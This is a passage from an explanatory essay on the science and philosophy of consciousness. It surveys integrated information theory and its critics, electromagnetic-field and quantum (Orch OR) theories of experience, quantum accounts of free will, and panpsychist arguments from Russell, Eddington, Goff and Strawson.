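A subject with n units can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 distinctions and up to 2^(2ⁿ − 1) − 1 relations. Three units allow up to 7 distinctions and 127 relations, and five allow up to 31 distinctions and about 2.1 billion relations. Tononi and Boly take Φ to be the amount of experience, and the pattern of distinctions and relations to be what the experience is like.

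The theory has a fairly detailed account of why visual experience seems spread out in space. In a grid of connected units, groups of neighbours form distinctions that overlap in the same pattern as the spots we can pick out visually. A chain of units connected in only one direction has a lopsided structure, which Tononi's group matches to the feeling of time passing. Barrett and colleagues point out that no other major theory has explained these features. Still, a list of overlapping districts in a city could have the same pattern as the grid. Tononi and Boly would answer that the list has no effect on itself. But then the effects must explain why there is an experience at all, and the pattern explains only how it is arranged.

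### One program on two machines

Since φs depends on how units affect one another, two machines can run the same program and differ in whether they feel anything. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) notes that two systems can have different values of φs even if they go through the same overall changes of state.

Tononi and Boly cite work by Graham Findlay and colleagues (2024) on a simple stored-program computer that simulates an even simpler network of logic gates. The computer matches the network's behaviour, but its hardware divides into many small modules with trivial values of Φ. These modules stay much the same whatever the computer simulates, and the result holds for computers of any size. Tononi and Christof Koch had predicted something similar in *Consciousness* (2014), because each element of a digital circuit connects to only a few others.

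Kanai and Ma object that treating hardware elements as the units is itself a choice made by an outside observer. If we start from the system's own states and transitions, we might find larger units, such as the stored voltage of each simulated neuron. The theory allows for larger units, since it compares every way of grouping the parts, in space and in time, and keeps the one with the highest φs. But each larger unit must also be integrated on its own, and a stored number may not be if the memory cells that hold it don't act on one another. Kanai and Ma accept that whether a simulation could have experience depends on whether the theory is right to allow only one such grouping.

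The probabilities also cover states that never occur, so units that stay inactive can contribute to an experience. Maudlin found it hard to accept that an idle connection could affect what a person feels. Tononi and Boly, however, build this into the theory because they hold that a thing's nature consists in what it has the power to do.

### A ring that chooses nothing

*Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (Mayeux, 2026) gives a simple example of a system that the 2023 version of the theory counts as a subject. The system is a circle of units, each either on or off. At each step, a unit's new state depends on its own current state and those of the next two units clockwise. It turns on if an odd number of those three are on. Here is one step for eight units, numbered clockwise.

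| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | on | on | off | on | off | off | off | off |
| Number on among the three | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Next | off | off | on | on | off | off | on | off |

If all the units are on, each of them counts three and stays on, so the ring never changes again.

Mayeux's results apply to rings of eight or more units whose number isn't divisible by three. In these rings, each state has exactly one possible predecessor. In a ring of six, by contrast, the pattern on, on, off, on, on, off leads to all units being off, and so does the state in which all units are already off. The ring's present state therefore doesn't determine its previous one.

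To find φs for the all-on state, we count the units that a cut would affect. Each affected unit's next state is certain before the cut but has a probability of 1/2 after it, so a cut that affects D units lowers the probability of the right next state from 1 to 1/2ᴰ. The loss is therefore D. In the ring of eight, cutting off the inputs to one unit gives a loss of 1 over seven possible connections, or about 0.14 per connection. Another cut divides the ring into arcs of two, three and three units and gives a loss of 4 over 36 possible connections, or about 0.11 per connection. Mayeux proves that no cut with a loss of 3 or less has such a low ratio. φs is the loss at the cut with the lowest ratio, so it is at least 4 for the whole ring.

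Every smaller set of units scores below 4. Removing a unit leaves a loose end, so a cut that affects only one unit can split the rest into two nearly equal halves. For a set of seven of the eight units, this limits φs to 3.5. The whole ring therefore scores higher than any of its parts, whatever state it is in, and is a subject.

In the all-on state, Mayeux also proves a lower limit on Φ for a ring of N units:

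Φ ≥ 2^⌊N²/8⌋ × 2⁻ᴺ / (2N) − 1

The brackets round N²/8 down. For 20 units the right-hand side is 2⁵⁰ × 2⁻²⁰ / 40 − 1, or about 2.7 × 10⁷. For 40 units it is about 1.8 × 10⁴⁶. The numbers grow fast because every arc of three or more units is a distinction, and any collection of two or more arcs that share a unit adds a relation. Each additional arc through the same unit roughly doubles the number of such collections. Mayeux proved both results in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

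The ring has no options and compares nothing. From the all-on state it does nothing, but under the 2023 definitions it is a subject of experience with a very large Φ. If the theory is right, experience does not require any kind of choice.

### What the 2026 formula changed

In April 2026 Tononi's group changed the definition of φs, which reverses the result for Mayeux's ring. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026) argue in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* that a system can't make a difference to itself if only one next state is possible. It must have alternatives (differentiation) and favour one of them (specification).

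Their simplest example is a single on–off unit that keeps its current state with probability p and otherwise switches. Its differentiation is −log₂ p and its specification is p × log₂(2p). A single unit has no parts to separate, so φs is the smaller of these two values.

| p | Differentiation | Specification | φs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.744 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
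| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For larger systems, the new formula is

φs = min(φ for causes, φ for effects, ii)

where ii is the smallest of the differentiation and specification values for causes and effects. The 2023 version had only the first two terms.

The next state of Mayeux's ring is always certain, so its differentiation is 0. The new formula therefore gives a φs of 0, and the ring isn't a subject. A little noise in each unit should raise φs above 0 again, but Mayeux's proof doesn't cover noisy rings, so it doesn't establish whether the whole would still score higher than its parts.

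The revision still allows some simple subjects. Tanabe proves that a ring of imperfect copiers has a positive φs by the new formula, and that for ten units φs peaks at 0.94, when each unit copies correctly about 94 per cent of the time. No smaller group in such a ring can act back on itself, so the whole ring is a subject unless it belongs to a larger system with a higher φs. The simplest possible subject is a single unit that usually, but not always, stays in the same state.

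Mayner and colleagues based the change on an argument about what existence requires, not on an experiment. The change can also alter which units make up a subject. In one of their examples, two units can be treated as a pair or as a single larger unit. With the noise set at 5 per cent, the old formula favoured the single unit, while the new one favours the pair. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use φs to decide what feels, because no observation has yet shown that the new formula identifies subjects better than the old one.

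### Aaronson's grids

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised the best-known objection of this kind in 2014. He showed that, by the theory's mathematics, a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have a huge Φ, even if all its gates were inactive. He thought it absurd that such a grid could be highly conscious and concluded the theory was wrong.

Tononi accepts the consequence. He and a colleague pointed out in 2008 that grids could have a high Φ, and Tononi and Boly say that Aaronson has added only his intuition that grids are too simple to feel. That intuition is weak evidence, as was the intuition about Block's nation.

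Barrett and colleagues offer a partial defence. An inactive grid stays inactive, so its experience would never change. On the theory's account of space, the grid would experience an empty expanse, with no objects and no sense of time. They argue that a high Φ shouldn't by itself count as a lot of consciousness, and propose also measuring how much an experience varies over time and how complex its structure is. The grid would score very low on those measures. This makes the conclusion less strange, though the theory still implies that the grid would feel something.

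It can be reasonable to accept a theory over an intuition if the theory has proved reliable enough elsewhere. Newton's physics implied that the Moon is constantly falling, which sounds wrong, but Newton could use it to predict the Moon's path. Tononi and Boly say their theory deserves trust because it explains human experience. How much trust it deserves depends on whether anyone has tested Φ itself.

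### The unfolding argument

Adrien Doerig and colleagues (2019) argued that nobody could properly test integrated information theory. They relied on the mathematical result that, for any network with feedback, we can design one without feedback that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.

One way to do this is to copy the network once for each time step and let each copy send signals only to the next. The parity detector normally feeds its running state back to itself. We could replace it with a row of four stages, each processing one digit and passing the result on. The row would give the same answers for inputs of up to four digits. But later stages never affect earlier ones, so we can separate the stages with a cut that removes only backward connections. Since there are none, the cut changes nothing, and the row has a φs of 0.

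An unfolded copy of your brain would talk, flinch and complain of toothache as you do, but integrated information theory implies that it would feel nothing. Doerig and colleagues concluded that the theory is either false or untestable, because researchers must rely on what people say and do to find out what they experience.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, constructed two networks that respond to inputs in exactly the same way at the moment when both give their output. One is a feedback network of four noisy units with a φs of 0.28, and the other is a chain without feedback, with a φs of 0. No number of trials that record only this behaviour could tell them apart, but recording from one unit inside the network should identify which one it is, with odds of 20 to 1, after about 17 trials.

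Looking inside can therefore show which network is integrated, but not whether that network feels anything. Tononi and Boly reply that the unfolding argument assumes what it needs to prove, because if we define experience by what a system does, systems that do the same things must have the same experience. They instead define experience by what each of us finds through introspection. They add that their own group had already used the same mathematical result to show that equal behaviour needn't mean equal experience.

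This is a good reply to a functionalist, but the difficulty about evidence doesn't depend on functionalism. As with Chalmers's Robot, the unfolded brain would make every report you make, so anyone who dismisses its reports needs a reason to accept yours. Tononi and Boly can say that each person starts with their own case and then looks for what changes in the brain when experience fades, as it does in dreamless sleep. This can show that integration goes with experience in brains like ours, but it doesn't show that the unfolded copy would lack experience, because nobody could learn that from its behaviour.

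### No value for any real system

Nobody has ever measured Φ, even in human brains. Barrett and colleagues point out that researchers have calculated it only for toy systems, whose units have a few fixed states and change together in discrete steps. They also argue that Φ has no well-defined value for most real systems, including brains.

Integrated information theory uses the probability of a system's next state given only its present one. Imagine a lamp that is on for two seconds, then off for two, and so on. If we record only whether it is on, we can't work out whether it will be on a second later, because that also depends on how long it has been on or off. Adding the lamp's timer to our description solves the problem. But the theory requires us to compare every way of describing a system, and its formula gives no unique answer for descriptions that leave out the timer. In 2019, Barrett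 and a colleague considered a repair that treats all possible histories as equally likely, but found that it doesn't always produce a stable result.

Continuous quantities are also a problem because the formula starts by treating every possible state as equally likely. That makes sense for an on–off unit but not for a voltage with no strict upper or lower limit. The most successful theories in fundamental physics describe continuous fields that change in continuous time. Barrett and colleagues conclude that integrated information theory must be restated in terms of fields if it is to describe experience at this level.

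They also object when researchers say that they have approximated Φ in patients. The perturbational complexity index, a measure of how the brain responds to a magnetic pulse, is only a proxy for Φ, just as a country's economic output is only a proxy for its standard of living, because no formula connects the two. Newton's theory does approximate Einstein's, since physicists can calculate how far apart the two predictions will be. The index's success gives some support to the idea that integration matters, but the same results could also support other theories.

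Better recordings might not be enough to solve these problems, because φs can jump. In Mayeux's ring, the weakest cut was the one with the smallest loss per possible connection, but φs was the total loss from that cut. If a tiny change in the system makes a different cut the weakest, the total can suddenly rise or fall. He and colleagues describe a four-unit network in which an arbitrarily small drop in one unit's reliability lowers φs from 1.13 to 0.33, yet the network's full structure of causes and effects hardly changes and the same units still form the subject. They found 849 such jumps while exploring 400 random networks. Near a jump, an experimenter may need a vast number of trials to tell which side the system is on.

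### Free will

Tononi and Boly use the same structure to explain choice. Suppose you are deciding between two job offers. They locate the alternatives in your mind rather than in the outside world. On their theory, these alternatives, your reasons, and the feeling that you have to choose are all part of the pattern of distinctions and relations that makes up your experience.

They then argue that you, not your neurons, cause the decision. Only a subject exists in its own right, and the neurons that make it up don't exist separately alongside it. Since only what exists can cause anything, your experienced reason causes your decision, even if a neuroscientist could have predicted it. If you had strong reasons, you should normally make the same choice again in the same circumstances. The units must behave somewhat randomly, but only because the theory now requires this for a subject to exist.

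One could accept every value of φs and still reject this argument. The formula identifies the most integrated set of units, but it doesn't show that the other sets don't exist or have no effects. A surgeon who stimulates a few neurons can change what a person does. Tononi and Boly would say that the neurons exist only from the surgeon's point of view, but this follows from their theory of existence, not from the calculation.

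The theory makes experience necessary for free will but not sufficient. A person also has to imagine alternatives, weigh them against reasons and goals, and control the resulting action. Tononi and Boly think that people can have vivid experiences while doing none of this, for example in some dreams and in meditative states without thoughts or a sense of self. They also expect computers to match everything we do without feeling anything, so on their view a robot lawnmower can choose but has no free will.

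Mayner and colleagues use the words more loosely. They link differentiation to having alternatives and specification to selecting one of them, and suggest that this is the relevant sense of a "true decision". By that standard, even the single noisy unit comes close to making decisions. But it doesn't compare its two possible next states, so it doesn't choose in the way the lawnmower does.

Tononi and Boly predict that voluntary actions begin within the set of neurons that forms the subject, while reflexes don't. This would help explain why the one who feels is normally the one who acts. But they also think that the front of the brain is mostly outside the subject, and that people compare the contents of their experience through loops that pass through this frontal region. If so, you feel both job offers in one part of your brain, and much of the work of comparing them happens in another part,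 where nothing is felt.

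## Looking for the ingredient in electromagnetic fields and quantum processes

When you watch a barking dog, you experience its colour, shape and bark as one scene, although separate groups of neurons process each of them. Psychologists call the question of how this happens the binding problem. Integrated information theory tries to solve it by measuring how separate units affect one another. Other researchers prefer to start with something already unified, such as an electromagnetic field, which spreads through space without gaps, or a pair of entangled particles, which physicists can describe completely as a pair but not individually. An experience seems to be unified in some such way, while a collection of cells doesn't.

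### McFadden's electromagnetic field

Johnjoe McFadden, a geneticist at the University of Surrey, thinks that experience is information in the brain's electromagnetic field. In *Integrating information in the brain's EM field* (2020), he argues that computers and networks of neurons integrate information only over time. An AND gate's output depends on what its two inputs were a moment ago, and they may have changed by the time the output appears. The single output bit also can't record both inputs. In a field, by contrast, the contributions from all sources overlap in the same space at the same time.

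Neurons produce this field by moving ions through their membranes. A single neuron disturbs the field only weakly, and the disturbance reaches at most about 200 neighbours. These disturbances add up like Earl Miller's brain waves, so the field is strong only when many neurons fire in step. The theory predicts that experience accompanies synchronised firing. In one experiment that McFadden cites, slow oscillations of the field in a monkey's visual cortex matched what the monkey perceived, but the firing rates of neurons in the same areas didn't. Neurons also fire in step during epileptic seizures, when people lose consciousness. McFadden answers that the field carries almost no information about the world during a seizure.

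McFadden thinks the field also acts back on the neurons. Suppose a neuron fires when the voltage across its membrane rises to −55 millivolts. At −70, a half-millivolt push from the field makes no difference, but at −55.3, the same push makes the neuron fire. The field would therefore matter most when a decision is finely balanced. McFadden identifies this influence with free will, although he holds that it is entirely causal.

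This would also explain why we can whistle while cycling but can't do long division while chatting. McFadden thinks that evolution shielded some circuits from the field, so they can work at the same time without our awareness. He thinks other circuits came to rely on the field, and their signals interfere with one another like ripples on a pond.

### What the evidence on fields shows

Neurons in slices of brain tissue and in whole animals have changed their firing when experimenters applied artificial fields about as strong as the brain's own. McFadden (2025), in *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, adds a study of fruit flies in which taste neurons influenced one another through fields. He also cites work on working memory by Dimitris Pinotsis and Miller, in which the neurons that represented a remembered item changed from trial to trial while the electric field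 stayed more stable. His appeal to magnetic stimulation is less persuasive because the pulses produce much stronger fields in the brain than neurons do.

These results make it likely that fields affect how neurons fire, but blood flow affects neurons too, and few people think that blood flow is experience. To test the idea directly, researchers would have to change the field without changing the firing, then check whether the person's experience had changed. But the person can report a change only if some neurons fire differently, so a report could never show whether experience depends on the field or on the firing.

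### Why the brain's field and not a radio's?

McFadden says that an electromagnetic field must meet two conditions to be conscious. It must be complex enough to encode complex computations, and it must be able to communicate its contents to another conscious being, which in practice means having access to muscles. He thinks that only the fields inside brains meet both, which would rule out the radio waves that carry speech and music. *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia* (2023) nevertheless concludes that his theory seems to entail a form of panpsychism, because the theory treats information as conscious at every level.

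Under McFadden's first condition, a field feels something only when it carries out the right computation, so we still have to find out which computation that is. The second condition rules out the creature that has a dull ache and can't do anything about it, because McFadden thinks awareness is meaningless unless it can communicate. That explains why scientists couldn't study the creature, but it doesn't show that the creature couldn't exist. *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality* (2023) describes Susan Pockett's rival theory, in which experience is a by-product of patterns in the field. Her theory allows for the aching creature, but an ingredient without effects would play no part in what people say about their experiences.

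A field may also lack the right kind of unity. McFadden says that the universe has only one electromagnetic field, so the field alone can't separate your experience from that of the person next to you. He separates them by arguing that disturbances in the field fade with distance unless synchronised neurons relay them. This lets him explain why split-brain patients sometimes seem to have two separate streams of experience after surgeons cut the main bundle of nerves between the hemispheres. But then the connections between neurons determine where one subject ends and another begins.

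The field at a single point also doesn't show how much each source contributed. If the contributions add up to 5, they could be 2 and 3 or 1 and 4, and a neuron at that point would be affected the same way in either case. McFadden finds the same fault in the AND gate. A phone can extract one film from several overlapping Wi-Fi signals, but only by following the field over time.

McFadden describes a very simple field computer, with two transmitters and a receiver that responds only when both are oscillating. It makes no choices, and under his conditions it is too simple to feel anything. Ordinary computers don't meet his conditions either, however powerful they are, because engineers design them to keep fields from interfering with their circuits. He proposes building a machine whose logic gates both produce a shared field and respond to it. A chip that Adrian Thompson evolved may have been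 a first step toward this. It could tell two tones apart, but did so less well when researchers removed components that weren't wired to the rest of the circuit.

### Penrose and Hameroff's theory

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff look for experience inside the neuron. Their theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), has four main steps.

1. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of mechanical rules for proving theorems, if it covers enough arithmetic, leaves some true statement unproved. Penrose argues that a mathematician can see that this statement is true, so human understanding can't consist in running a program.
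2. A computer can simulate nearly all of known physics, so Penrose looks for an exception. In quantum theory a particle can be in a superposition of two places, yet we only ever find it in one. He proposes that superpositions collapse by themselves, in a way no program could calculate.
3. A mass in two places at once bends space and time in two ways at once. The greater the difference, the sooner the superposition collapses.
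4. Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, protein tubes about 25 nanometres wide that support a cell and help to move material around inside it. Each collapse there is a moment of experience, and its result influences how the neuron fires.

The usual objection to the first step is that the mathematician must know the rules are consistent to see that Gödel's statement is true. If our own reasoning follows some very complicated set of rules, we may be unable to know that those rules are consistent. Penrose's argument, like Searle's Chinese room, is about understanding rather than feeling, so even if he is right about mathematics, connecting collapse with feeling requires a further argument.

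The third step has a formula. A superposition lasts for about

t ≈ ħ / E_G

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E_G is the gravitational energy it would take to pull the two versions of the mass apart. Penrose and Hameroff first chose a t of 25 milliseconds, to match brain waves at 40 hertz. This makes E_G about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules. According to Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, that requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ molecules of tubulin, the protein that microtubules are made of. A later version sets t at 10⁻⁷ seconds. Since a shorter time needs a larger energy, it requires about 10¹⁵ tubulins, or one in every ten thousand in the brain.

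The basic ingredient here is the collapse. Any isolated superposition that reached the threshold would have at least a primitive form of experience, without needing to compare options.

### Could a superposition last in a warm brain?

A superposition stops behaving like one when its surroundings disturb it, which physicists call decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that decoherence would happen in a microtubule within about 10⁻¹³ seconds. For a collapse after 25 milliseconds, the superposition would have to last about 250 billion times longer than that.

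Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had assumed the two versions of the superposed matter were tens of nanometres apart, whereas in Orch OR the distance is about the width of an atomic nucleus. With this and other corrections, they calculated that the superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They also suggested that the water and proteins around a microtubule might protect the superposition for longer.

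Even the corrected time is 250 to 2,500 times too short for the original theory. It is long enough for the later version, but that version requires about 50,000 times as many tubulins to stay in superposition together, which gives their surroundings far more chances to disturb them.

Researchers have found some quantum effects in microtubules outside the body. Ma and Wang describe experiments in which energy from light travelled about 6.6 nanometres along a microtubule and lasted about 10⁻⁸ seconds, which is hard to explain without quantum theory. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (2026) reports that the anaesthetic etomidate cut the distance to 5.6 nanometres and isoflurane cut it to 5.8. That fits the theory, but 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of one tubulin molecule, and the theory requires 10¹⁵ of them to act together.

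### The anaesthetised rats

If anaesthetics work by disturbing microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules should delay the anaesthetics' effect. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this on eight male rats in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. They put each rat in a chamber with 4 per cent isoflurane, repeatedly turned it on its back, and timed how long it took until the rat failed to right itself within 30 seconds. They did this in several sessions before and after injecting the rat with the stabiliser epothilone B. The people measuring didn't know when a rat had received the drug.

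After the injection, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds), and seven of the eight took longer. The standardised effect size was very large (Cohen's d = 1.9).

The main weakness is that the sessions with the drug always came after the sessions without it, and rats can become tolerant to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could account for at most about 40 of the 69 seconds. But when they left out eight extreme measurements, the confidence interval for the whole difference fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, a range that 40 seconds of tolerance would almost entirely cover. Rats that had not received the drug also slowed by 69 seconds, though over a much longer period of about 70 days of sessions. The effect may well be real, since Ma and Wang report that a later study in mice, using other microtubule drugs, broadly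 reproduced it.

If so, the result shows that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia, but not that they do so through quantum effects. Khan and colleagues accept that isoflurane might interfere with the transport of material inside neurons, which could weaken the signals between them. They consider their result a stricter test of Orch OR than of its rivals, because only Orch OR specifically predicted it. That is fair, but the result gives Orch OR limited support because rival theories can also accommodate it. The experiment also measured when the rats stopped turning over, which doesn't establish when they stopped feeling.

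Isotope experiments can isolate a quantum property more cleanly. The physicist Matthew Fisher proposed that the brain stores quantum information in the spins of atomic nuclei. Calcium-43 has a nuclear spin and calcium-40 doesn't, but they are chemically almost identical. Ma and Wang describe an experiment in which lowering the calcium in the brains of mice deepened their anaesthesia. Injecting either isotope reversed the effect equally well, which counts against a role for calcium's spin. Xenon isotopes with and without spin seem to differ in strength as anaesthetics, though there are other possible explanations.

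### Experience as a state, choice as an outcome

The physicist Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano and Federico Faggin, who helped to design the first commercial microprocessor, give experience and choice separate places in quantum theory. A qubit, the simplest quantum system, can be in the state

a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, with |a|² + |b|² = 1

A measurement gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². Such a state is pure, meaning there is nothing more to know about it. A mixed state also includes an observer's ignorance, as when someone describes a coin hidden under a hand as half heads and half tails.

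D'Ariano and Faggin (2020), in *Hard Problem and Free Will*, propose that a system's pure state is its experience, and that the outcome of a measurement is its free choice. They give two reasons for the first claim. You have one definite experience at a time, not a range of possible ones, so the state can't be mixed. And nobody else can have your experience, just as nobody can copy an unknown quantum state or read it in full. But a simpler explanation of this privacy is that nobody else has your brain.

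They call a choice *free* if an outside observer can't predict it, no matter how much the observer knows. Quantum outcomes fit this description on the standard interpretation of quantum theory.

This is the clearest attempt to make experience and choice both basic and distinct. The simplest subject would be a single qubit in a pure state. As long as nobody measures it, it changes predictably, so it would have experiences but make no free choices. A system can't make free choices without having experiences, because every free choice is the outcome of a state that the system experiences.

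But a measurement outcome isn't a choice like the robot lawnmower's, because the qubit doesn't compare options. If the mower used a qubit to decide between two equally good actions, only the tie-break would be free in D'Ariano and Faggin's sense. They say their theory gives experience the power to cause things, but over many trials a qubit with |a|² = 0.8 will produce 0 about 80 per cent of the time, regardless of any preference it might have.

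They count a system as one subject if its state is pure and stays pure as it changes, and if no part of it meets the same condition. This gives the subject an exact boundary, but decoherence destroys purity. Tegmark's problem therefore applies to any quantum state in a warm brain that has to last as long as an experience.

D'Ariano and Faggin think that memories are classical, meaning that the brain stores them as ordinary information. No one can recreate a quantum state perfectly from such a record. The best possible average match between the original and the recalled state is

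F = (M + 1) / (M + d)

where M is the number of copies of the experience available to record, and d is the number of states of the system that a single measurement could tell apart with certainty. For one qubit, d is 2, so one copy gives a match of 2/3 and ten copies give 11/12. They suggest treating M as a measure of attention and using memory experiments to estimate d. But a psychologist would have to compare the memory with the original experience, which on their theory nobody else can read.

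### When particles are "free"

The mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen used the word "free" in a similar way in their free will theorem, published in 2006 and strengthened in 2009. The theorem concerns particles for which a certain measurement, made along three directions at right angles to each other, always gives two 1s and one 0. Two such particles can be entangled so that measuring both along the same direction always gives the same result.

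1. Suppose that everything in a particle's past fixes its answers in advance.
2. One experimenter measures the first particle along three directions, while another, far away, measures its twin along only one. No signal can pass between them in time.
3. Since the twins must agree, the first particle's answer along a given direction can't depend on which other two directions the experimenter picked.
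4. The particle would therefore need a fixed list with a 0 or a 1 for every direction. But mathematicians have found a set of 33 directions for which no list gives two 1s and one 0 in every group of three at right angles.

So if the past doesn't determine which directions the experimenters choose, it doesn't determine the particle's measurement result. Someone who thinks the past determines everything can reject that condition. Others allow faster-than-light influences, as David Bohm's version of quantum theory does.

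Conway and Kochen use "free" to mean only that nothing earlier determines what happens. They suggested that the freedom of particles might be the source of our own, but the theorem doesn't imply that a particle compares options or feels anything, so a particle can be free in this sense without choosing. The lawnmower does choose, even though earlier events determine what it does.

### Why choosing needs more than quantum states

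Adlam, McQueen and Waegell argue in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) that a purely quantum system can't make choices like the mower's. They say an agent must build a model of its surroundings, use it to predict the result of each action, and reliably take the best action. The agent needs two copies of the model to try two actions on it.

Imagine a machine that copies |0⟩ as |00⟩ and |1⟩ as |11⟩. Quantum theory is linear, so what the machine does to a superposition follows from what it does to each part:

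a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ → a|00⟩ + b|11⟩

But two independent copies of the original would be

a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩

These are the same only if a or b is 0. The machine can therefore copy 0s and 1s but not superpositions. The best possible machine can make two approximate copies, each with an average match of 5/6 to the original. The match falls towards 2/3 as the machine makes more copies, while a randomly chosen state would have an average match of 1/2.

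Adlam and colleagues then suppose that the agent is given perfect copies of a qubit that it wants to end up as 0. The qubit starts in a state that would give 0 with a probability of 0.75. The agent can leave it alone or swap its 0 and 1, which would lower the probability to 0.25. It tests each action on a spare copy and uses the results to control what it does to the remaining copy. Because the tests also end in superpositions, the agent partly performs both actions, and the probability of getting 0 is 0.625, lower than if it had left the qubit alone without deliberating.

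The difficulty disappears if the agent knows in advance that its surroundings contain only clear 0s and 1s, because it can then copy them freely and always pick the right action. Adlam and colleagues conclude that choosing requires this kind of classical information. A large object normally has it, because decoherence leaves the object in one of a stable set of states that others can copy.

D'Ariano and Faggin include classical information and measurement in their theory, so their conscious agents aren't purely quantum. But the argument is a problem for their account of memory. They suggest that the brain prepares the same experience many times to record it. Adlam and colleagues point out that if the experience is an unknown quantum state, the brain can't produce the copies. If the brain already knows enough about the state to copy it, the impossibility of copying can't explain why experience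 is private.

The argument leaves open the possibility that a pure quantum state feels something. But if it does, experience and deliberation have to take place in different parts of the brain's physics. As in Tononi and Boly's account of choice, much of the comparing would then happen where nothing is felt, and the theory would have to explain why we can feel ourselves deliberating.

### Has the gap closed or moved?

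Ma and Wang examined Orch OR, Fisher's theory and some disputed brain scans that may show entanglement, and concluded that none of them explains how quantum processes give rise to experience. For example, Orch OR doesn't specify which collapse would feel like seeing red. Penrose and Hameroff suggest that a collapse gives access to simple qualities of experience already present in the geometry of space and time. That moves Levine's explanatory gap from the brain to space and time, where it is even harder to investigate.

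McFadden says that experience is what integrated information feels like from the point of view of the field. He compares this to how a field can look electric to one observer and magnetic to another who is moving, and asks us to imagine a photon's point of view. But both observers describe measurements, and neither description includes a feeling. Relativity doesn't give a photon a point of view in that sense either, because no observer can travel alongside one.

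D'Ariano and Faggin assume that a system experiences its own information. Like Chalmers, they treat experience as fundamental, as physicists treat electric charge. Physicists accepted charge because the equations containing it predicted forces that anyone could measure. But D'Ariano and Faggin's assumption changes none of quantum theory's predictions. They propose looking for signs that the brain uses entangled states, but finding them wouldn't show that anything felt those states, because we would expect the same measurements either way.

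## Treating experience as a basic feature of matter

Two electrons a nanometre apart push each other away with a force of about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ newtons. Physicists calculate this force, F, from the two charges and the distance between them:

F = k × q₁ × q₂ / r²

The equation describes what charge does. If we ask what charge *is*, a physicist can only describe more of its effects, such as how it makes an electron's path curve in a magnetic field. Some philosophers think experience is part of what equations like this one leave out.

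Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that physics describes the structure of the world but not what has that structure. Similarly, the table for the parity detector shows how S1 leads to S2 but not what S1 is made of. We can open the detector and find relays, but for electrons, physics gives us only more descriptions of how one state leads to another.

In *The Nature of the Physical World* (1928), the astronomer Arthur Eddington described an exam question that asks how fast an elephant slides down a grassy hillside. The student replaces the elephant with a mass of two tons, the hillside with an angle and the grass with a coefficient of friction. Each number is a reading on some instrument, and physics connects the readings. Eddington thought that something must lie behind the readings, and that in the case of our own brains, we know this something includes experience.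 He found it silly to assume that matter has a nature at odds with thought and then wonder where thought comes from.

In *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem*, Goff turns this into an argument from simplicity. All we know about what matter is in itself is that some of it is conscious. It is simpler to suppose that the rest has the same kind of nature than that it has a different, unknown one. Goff compares this reasoning to the case of special relativity, which physicists accepted as the most elegant theory that fitted their measurements of light.

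The comparison is generous to panpsychism, because special relativity also made a prediction that physicists could check, that moving clocks run slow. Brains are also a tiny and unusual sample of the matter in the universe, so generalising from them to electrons is a bit like generalising from the Earth to every planet. Some philosophers deny that matter needs a hidden nature, and think that an electron is nothing more than what it does.

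In *Building minds*, Lewtas (2017) accepts panpsychism but rejects this argument for it. We can no more see how charge could come from feeling than how feeling could come from charge. If an electron's charge were in itself a faint ache, the ache would not explain why electrons repel one another.

### Strawson's argument

Galen Strawson, who invented the Weather Watchers, reached panpsychism by another route in *Realistic Monism* (2006).

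1. Experience is real, and it is physical, because everything real is physical.
2. When parts make up something with a new property, something about the parts must account for it. No single water molecule is liquid, but molecules that slide past one another make a liquid.
3. Nothing about parts that were wholly without experience could account for experience in this way.
4. Some of the basic parts of the world must therefore have experience.

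The second step excludes what Strawson calls brute emergence, in which a new property appears for no reason at all. He requires only that there be a reason, even if humans can't see it.

That makes the third step hard to establish. We can't see how unfeeling parts could make something that feels, but Nagel's early Greek philosopher couldn't see how matter could be energy. Scientific American's *Is Consciousness Part of the Fabric of the Universe?* describes a 2023 debate with Goff in which the physicist Sean Carroll gave the usual physicalist answer. Carroll thinks consciousness is a real feature of large systems, as temperature is a feature of a gas, although no single molecule has a temperature. Strawson could reply that the gas supports his case, since physicists can derive its temperature from the motion of its molecules. Nobody has a similar derivation for experience. Physicalists hope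 to find one, but Strawson argues that they never will.

### Felt and unfelt ingredients

Panpsychists think that some basic physical things have experience, but they don't have to think that tables do. Lewtas allows that quarks might be conscious even if electrons aren't, and that brains might be conscious even if trees aren't.

Lewtas also describes what a quark's experience would be like. It would have no parts and never change, because a quark has no internal structure or processes. It might be a plain experience of red, which represents nothing and responds to nothing. A quark could have several such experiences, say of red and of the taste of brine, but each would belong to a separate subject. Such a subject is even simpler than the creature with a dull ache, and likewise has no need to choose. If Lewtas is right, matter normally has experience without choice.

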